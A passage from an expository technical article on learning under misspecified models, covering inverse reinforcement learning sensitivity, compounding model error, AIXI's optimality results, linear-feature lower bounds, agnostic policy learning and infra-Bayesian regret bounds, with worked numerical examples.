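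- The inferred reward function is certain to rank all policies correctly if and only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, possibly with a different β.
- It is certain to have the right optimal policies if and only if, in every state, the person takes every action with positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often.

Suppose a person values tea at 10, coffee at 1 and juice at 0, and picks their favorite 60% of the time, their second choice 30% and their third choice 10%, however large the differences in value. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that coffee is worth ln 2 = 0.69 less than tea, and juice ln 6 = 1.79 less. It correctly identifies tea as the best drink, but it also infers that the person would rather have coffee than a coin toss between tea and juice, because by its estimates the toss is worth on average 0.90 less than tea. In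 fact, the coin toss is worth 5 to this person and coffee is worth only 1.

The algorithm's model predicts the person's choices perfectly, with a KL divergence of zero, so it is correctly specified as a model of behavior. But it is wrong about how behavior relates to preferences, and more observations of the same choices would never reveal this error.

An algorithm that assumes people always act optimally does worse, because no error in that assumption is harmless, even by the weaker standard of finding the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate also proved that nearly all natural models of choice fail this standard if the algorithm has the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how actions change the world. They added that a slightly wrong discount factor would presumably still lead to inferred preferences similar to the true ones.

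*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in an algorithm's assumptions can lead to a large error in the reward function it infers. The paper uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. If actions have any effect on what happens next, an algorithm with the wrong discount factor cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, however small the error in the discount factor. The same is true of an algorithm with a wrong model of how actions change the world.

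This happens because many reward functions produce the same behavior. Suppose we add γ times some amount to the reward for entering a certain state, and subtract the full amount from the reward for every step that starts there. With discount factor γ, the later subtraction exactly cancels the bonus, so the person's choices do not change. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.99 therefore cannot determine whether the amount is zero or 1,000. But if the person's true discount factor is 0.98, an amount of 1,000 gives a bonus of 990 and a later subtraction worth only 980, for a net reward of 10. With an amount of 100,000, the net reward would be 1,000.

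Small errors in the observed behavior can also greatly change the inferred preference. Suppose a person chooses tea 50.1% of the time and coffee 49.9%, and the observer accidentally swaps the two figures. The inferred preference is then the opposite of the true one, at the maximum distance of 1. Skalse and Abate proved that every continuous model of choice, including Boltzmann rationality, is open to errors of this kind. In the drinks example, the mistake hardly matters, because the person barely cares which drink they get. The distance doesn't depend on the strength of preferences, so it can reach its maximum even when the error is trivial.

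These are worst-case results, and the worst cases may involve strange reward functions, such as one with a bonus of 99,000 that a later penalty almost cancels. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such functions in advance might restore some guarantees, but they acknowledge the risk of excluding the person's true reward function. Learning the model of choice from the same behavior is also difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate a person's preferences from their way of choosing.

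## What can be guaranteed for decisions when every hypothesis is wrong?

A Bayesian mixture predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis even if all its hypotheses are false. An agent that uses the mixture to choose actions has no similar guarantee. To choose well, it has to know what each action would lead to, but it only sees the results of the actions it takes.

Suppose a machine has two levers, where A always pays 0.5 and B would always pay 1. Under every one of the agent's hypotheses, A pays 0.5 and B pays nothing, so the agent always pulls A. It predicts every payoff perfectly and has zero log loss, but over a million rounds it earns 500,000 less than it could have. The mixture regret bound compares predictors only on the history that occurred, and on this history a predictor that knew the truth about B would have predicted no better.

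Supervised learning doesn't have this problem, because the learner can use the label to compute the loss of any prediction, not only the one it made. Here the agent could find out about B by pulling it once. Exploration takes many more trials when there are many actions, or when a good outcome depends on a long series of them.

### How a small error grows over many steps

Suppose a task takes H steps, and the state the agent reaches at each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent has a model that gives probabilities for the next state, given the current state and action. For every state and action, these probabilities are within ε of the true ones in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

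Fix a policy and compare a run in the model with a run in the real environment. We can pair the random draws so that, while the two runs are in the same state, they separate at the next step with probability at most ε. After t steps, they have separated with probability at most tε, so the expected reward at step t differs by at most tε. Adding this up over all H steps gives

ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2.

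This limits the error in the estimated value of one policy. An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate may overestimate that policy and underestimate the best one, so the value of its choice can fall short of the best by up to twice this limit, εH(H + 1).

The loss can grow this fast. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step along a ledge until it falls, and 0.99 for each step on a safe path. It falls off the ledge with probability 0.001 per step, but its model leaves out falls, so it chooses the ledge. Over 100 steps it expects to earn 95.1 instead of 99, a loss of 3.9. Over 1,000 steps it expects to earn 632 instead of 990, a loss of 358, which is about 92 times as large.

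Errors of this size barely affect log loss. If the true probability of an event is 0.5 and the model's is 0.501, ε is 0.001 and the excess log loss is about two millionths of a nat per step.

The derivation also requires the model to be accurate in every situation those policies might lead to, but a prediction bound covers only situations the agent has been in. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object to guarantees of this kind because realistic approximations often become inaccurate outside particular regions.

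### What AIXI's optimality results assume

AIXI, the agent that Marcus Hutter based on Solomonoff's prior, illustrates the gap between guarantees for predictions and guarantees for actions. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. The regret bound on its predictions holds even if none of these hypotheses is true.

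The known optimality results for such agents require one of the hypotheses to be true. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* assumes the data come from a source in a known, countable class. As in the matching-pennies example, an agent may then learn only the value of the policy it follows.

Even with a true hypothesis, the results for AIXI are weak. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The thesis proves that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. For any two policies that differ, some computable environment leads to the first point where they act differently, then rewards the first policy forever and never rewards the second, so the second cannot be at least as good everywhere. Even the policy of always pulling the worse lever is therefore Pareto optimal.

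We could instead average a policy's reward over all environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI does best by this standard, but only because the standard uses AIXI's own prior, which depends on the choice of universal machine.

Thompson sampling has a better guarantee. In the lever example, suppose the agent assigns a small probability to the hypothesis that B pays 1. Pulling A provides no evidence against this hypothesis, so an agent that acts on randomly drawn hypotheses will eventually draw it and try B. The thesis proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to the optimal value in any environment in the class. If the environment also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, its average regret per step goes to zero. But the guarantee covers only environments in the class, and an agent has no reason to try B if all its hypotheses predict that B pays nothing.

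### Linear features that are slightly wrong

A practical learner can't consider all computable environments, so theorists have used bandit problems to study whether a good approximation is enough. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses one of k actions and sees only that action's reward. To generalize between actions, a learner commonly describes each one by d numbers, called features, and estimates its reward as a weighted sum of them. This linear model is slightly wrong if no choice of weights predicts every reward exactly, but some choice predicts them all to within a small error ε.

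In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) found that such features can be almost useless. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives the bandit version of the argument. One action has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. Each action has a feature vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product between −ε and ε. If we use the rewarded action's features as the weights, the model predicts 1 for that action and a number within ε of 0 for every other action.

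This works whichever action is the winner, so the features don't help the learner find it. The learner has to try (k + 1)/2 actions on average, and k can be huge because high-dimensional spaces have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular vectors. With ε = 0.1 and 20,000 features, there can be 72 billion actions, and the search takes 36 billion tries on average.

Du and colleagues constructed an environment in which the learner's choices form a binary tree with H levels, and only one of the 2^(H−1) states at the bottom has a reward. For every policy, a linear function of the features approximates the policy's value from every state with an error of order √(H/d). Even though the learner knows how every action changes the state and is missing only the reward's location, it needs exponentially many trajectories to find a policy within 1/2 of the best with 90% probability. If the optimal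 values were exactly linear in the features, a polynomial number of trajectories would be enough in a deterministic environment like this one.

Lattimore and colleagues showed that a learner can avoid the long search if it accepts a larger loss. It queries a small set of actions, fits the weights by least squares, and picks the action with the highest estimated reward. They prove that we can choose the set so that errors of ε on the queried actions shift the estimate for any other action by at most ε√(2d). That action's true reward can differ from the linear model by another ε, so every estimate is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth. The learner may overestimate its choice and underestimate the best action, so its loss is at most

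2ε(1 + √(2d)).

This takes at most 4d ln ln d + 16 queries, however many actions there are. With 100 features and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most roughly 0.03 after about 630 queries, even with a billion actions.

The table gives the assumptions behind each result.

| Result | What the features predict | How the learner gets data | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The value of every policy, with an error of order √(H/d) | Any state on request, with known transitions | Some problems need exponentially many trajectories |
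| Lattimore and colleagues, bandits | The reward of every action, to within ε | Any action on request, without noise | A loss of order ε√d after roughly d queries |
| Lattimore and colleagues, many steps | The value of every policy, to within ε | Samples from any state and action on request | A loss of order ε√d/(1 − γ)² after a polynomial number of samples |

The positive and negative results are consistent because the factor √d in the positive guarantee makes it allow a loss larger than any possible reward in the hard examples. In the search among 72 billion actions, it allows a loss of 40, but no action has a reward above 1. In the tree, multiplying an error of order √(H/d) by √d gives a loss of order √H, while the total reward is at most 1. Van Roy and Dong (2019) similarly explain in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* that the positive results need sufficiently informative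 features, and that the features in the hard examples are uninformative even though they allow an accurate approximation.

Getting the loss close to ε may therefore take an enormous number of queries. For some sets of 1,001 features, a loss below 2ε takes at least 19 trillion queries on average, while about 7,800 are always enough for a loss of 92ε. In supervised learning, the squared error from a false linear model, averaged over inputs from the same distribution as the training data, is of order ε² once there are enough data, without a factor of d. A bandit learner instead chooses the action that looks best, and it may have badly overestimated that action's reward.

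The loss also grows with the length of the task. In the last row of the table, γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. With γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, and the total reward can be as high as 100. Ignoring constants, a learner with 100 features then needs them to be accurate to within 0.00001 to keep its loss to 1. Lattimore and colleagues believe that the factor of 1/(1 − γ)² cannot be improved.

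Du and colleagues prove another negative result, this time assuming no approximation error. Even if a linear rule picks the optimal action in every state by a clear margin, finding a good policy can take exponentially many trajectories. So a policy class can be too hard to learn even when it contains the best policy.

### Competing with the best policy in a class

Agnostic policy learning is the closest counterpart in reinforcement learning to agnostic PAC learning. The learner receives a class of policies and must, with high probability, return one whose expected reward is within ε of the best in the class. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) studies when this is possible without a model of the environment and without assuming that the class contains an optimal policy. Li still assumes that each run starts afresh in the same environment, where the next state depends only on the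 current state and action.

A learner with a small class of policies can test every one. Suppose the total reward of a run is between 0 and 1, and we want a policy whose expected reward is within 0.1 of the best in the class, with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, ten policies need about 1,200 runs each, or 12,000 in total. A million policies need about 3,500 runs each, or 3.5 billion in total. In supervised learning, about 3,500 examples would be enough for a million hypotheses, because each labeled example can be used to test all of them.

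The learner could instead act at random and reuse the same runs for all policies. But with two actions and 20 steps, only about one random run in a million matches a given policy at every step.

Li introduces the spanning capacity to describe which policy classes allow something better. It is roughly the largest number of different state-action pairs that policies in the class can reach at a single step of a deterministic environment. With two actions and 20 steps, the class of all policies has a capacity of 2²⁰, or about a million. The class of policies that each go right in exactly one state and left everywhere else has a capacity of only 21, even if there are infinitely many states, because such a policy can leave the all-left path at any of the 20 steps or not at all.

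Whether a small spanning capacity is enough depends on how the learner can collect data.

| Access | What the learner can do | Is a small spanning capacity enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model | Try any action in any state | Yes |
| Local simulator | Return to any state it has already visited | Yes |
| Online | Only start again from the beginning | Not in general |

For the first two kinds of access, small capacity is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every environment. Online learners need a further condition on the class, and Li lists their exact sample complexity as an open problem. A robot in the physical world usually has only online access, so the positive results mostly apply to simulators.

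These are worst-case results, but Li proves that agnostic policy learners cannot always take advantage of good coverage, which is one sign of an easy environment. Good coverage means that a single distribution over states and actions gives reasonable weight to everything the policies might visit. In one construction with good coverage, every algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Methods that learn value functions can exploit good coverage, but they make stronger assumptions about what their class can represent.

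This setting excludes environments that change between runs, perhaps because they contain an opponent who is also learning. Adversarial bandit theory allows rewards to change arbitrarily, but Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that its regret grows as the square root of the number of policies, which makes it useless for large policy classes.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

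*Infra-Bayesianism*, a sequence of posts by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, takes a different approach to non-realizability. It keeps the idea of a true hypothesis but lets a hypothesis leave some questions open. A hypothesis is now a set Ψ of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set must be closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. The expected value of a quantity f is its lowest expectation over the set:

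E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], over all distributions μ in Ψ.

The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent is guaranteed an expected value at least this high.

The hypothesis "every even bit is 0, and the odd bits are anything" corresponds to the set of all distributions over bit sequences that put zeros at the even positions with probability 1. The odd bits may be coin flips, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, or the choices of an opponent who has studied the agent. Suppose the agent can either pass on each bit or bet on it, winning 1 for a correct bet and losing 1 for a wrong one. A bet on 0 wins on every even bit under every distribution in the set. On an odd bit, either bet loses under some distribution, while passing loses nothing. The agent therefore bets on the even bits and passes on the odd ones, which guarantees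 it winnings of 500 over 1,000 bits.

A Bayesian might also know that the even bits are 0 but treat the odd bits as flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Suppose the odd bits actually alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. Before each 1, Laplace's rule gives even odds, so the Bayesian sees no advantage in betting. Before each 0, it gives a 1 the higher probability, so the Bayesian bets on 1 and loses. This happens on 250 of the 500 odd bits, so the Bayesian ends up with 250. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis makes no claim about the odd bits, so it is true even though all the Bayesian's hypotheses are false.

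An agent can also learn which partial hypothesis is true. Suppose it has four: the even bits are all 0, the even bits are all 1, the odd bits are all 0, or the odd bits are all 1. Each leaves the other half of the bits open, but an agent that knows it is true can guarantee itself a win of 1 on every pair of bits. The learner picks any hypothesis that the data have not refuted and bets on it until it fails. Each failed bet leaves the learner 2 short of the guarantee and rules out one hypothesis. At most three can fail, so the learner's regret never exceeds 6, whatever the values of the bits that the true hypothesis leaves open.

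### Updating without abandoning a good plan

When an agent uses a set of distributions, a simple form of updating can make it abandon its own plan. Suppose the set contains two distributions and their mixtures, and an event L has probability 1/2 under all of them. If L happens, the agent can make a bet.

| Distribution | Expected gain from the bet if L happens | Value the agent receives if L does not happen |
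|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 |
| Second | −1 | 4 |

In advance, planning to bet is worth 1 under the first distribution and 1.5 under the second, so its worst case is 1. Planning not to bet is worth 0 and 2, so its worst case is 0, and the agent should plan to bet. But if L happens and the agent considers only what can still happen, the worst case for betting is −1, so the agent refuses to bet.

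*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how infra-Bayesian updating avoids this. The agent stores an offset with each distribution, equal to the expected value from the branches that did not happen. Adding back the offsets, here 0 and 2, makes the comparison after L the same as before it, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

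Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first implementation, for problems in which actions do not change any state. Their agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learning agents when part of the environment had no known probabilities. It also chose the better option in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a million dollars in a box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a second box alone. These results show that the method can run, but they are weak evidence of its practical value, because we would expect an agent designed to maximize its worst-case outcome to do well on worst-case measures.

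### Regret bounds for partial hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy analyze repeated decisions in which each hypothesis assigns a set of outcome distributions to every action. Nature may choose from the true hypothesis's sets in any way, including in response to what the agent has done. They define regret over T rounds as

T × (the best worst-case reward under the true hypothesis) − (the agent's expected total reward).

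The usual standard for adversarial problems is the best fixed policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid it because in some such problems, regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length.

Their upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret to grow as a power of T below 1, so that average regret goes to zero. For tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. However, their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

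In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a simpler problem, in which a hypothesis consists of linear equations relating an action to the average outcome. Suppose a shopkeeper chooses how much to spend on each of two kinds of advertising and then sees the sales at two branches. A hypothesis might give expected total sales as a linear function of spending without specifying how the sales are split between the branches. If a sale earns 3 at one branch and 5 at the other, the guaranteed profit is calculated as if every sale earned 3, because the hypothesis allows all the sales to be at the first branch.

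The algorithm keeps a summary of the actions it has taken and their average outcomes. It scores each action by its worst outcome, with a penalty that makes outcomes unlike the earlier ones count for less, and picks the action with the highest score. It repeats this action until the average outcome differs clearly from what one would expect from the summary, then updates the summary. It can make only about log T updates, because each one at least doubles a measure of how much the summary covers. The algorithm may never learn some of the equations exactly, but this does not hurt its performance if the difference never affects the outcomes.

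Its regret is of order √T, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak say they proved a T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, and that the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T. AI models also drafted the detailed proofs in the appendix, which Kosoy and Pathak revised over several rounds. The result is recent, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

### Pessimism, computation and the return of realizability

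Planning for the worst case can waste opportunities. If the odd bits are in fact always 1, the agent that passes on them earns 500 when it could have earned 1,000. Appel and Kosoy address this by allowing several hypotheses to be true at once. If the class also contains "the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are 1", both hypotheses are true, and the agent must earn nearly 1,000 to have low regret against the second. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis in its class therefore does about as well as the most favorable true one guarantees. It may still miss a pattern that none of its hypotheses describes.

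Computation is a harder problem. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm requires the possible actions and the possible outcomes each to form a ball. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes instead form a simplex, as lists of probabilities that add up to one do, or if the actions form a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard, so a fast planner would not be enough by itself.

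The most basic objection is that this approach still assumes a weaker form of realizability. The agent no longer needs a complete description of the environment, but some set in its class must still contain the true environment. Suppose random errors turn 1% of the even bits into 1s. All four hypotheses in the learning example are now false, and the data will eventually refute them all. The hypothesis "each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.98, whatever came before" would be true and would guarantee an average of 0.96 per pair of bits, but the agent can use it only if someone has included it in the class.

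We could ensure that the class contains a true hypothesis by adding "anything can happen", but the best guarantee under that hypothesis is zero, which the agent can get by always passing. A weaker hypothesis is more likely to be true but gives a weaker guarantee. The designer therefore has to find hypotheses that are weak enough to be true and strong enough to be useful. Appel and Kosoy argue that this is much more realistic than asking for an exact model. For instance, a robot might have good probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for what people do. The guarantee still holds only if those probabilities are right and people's actions stay within the set.
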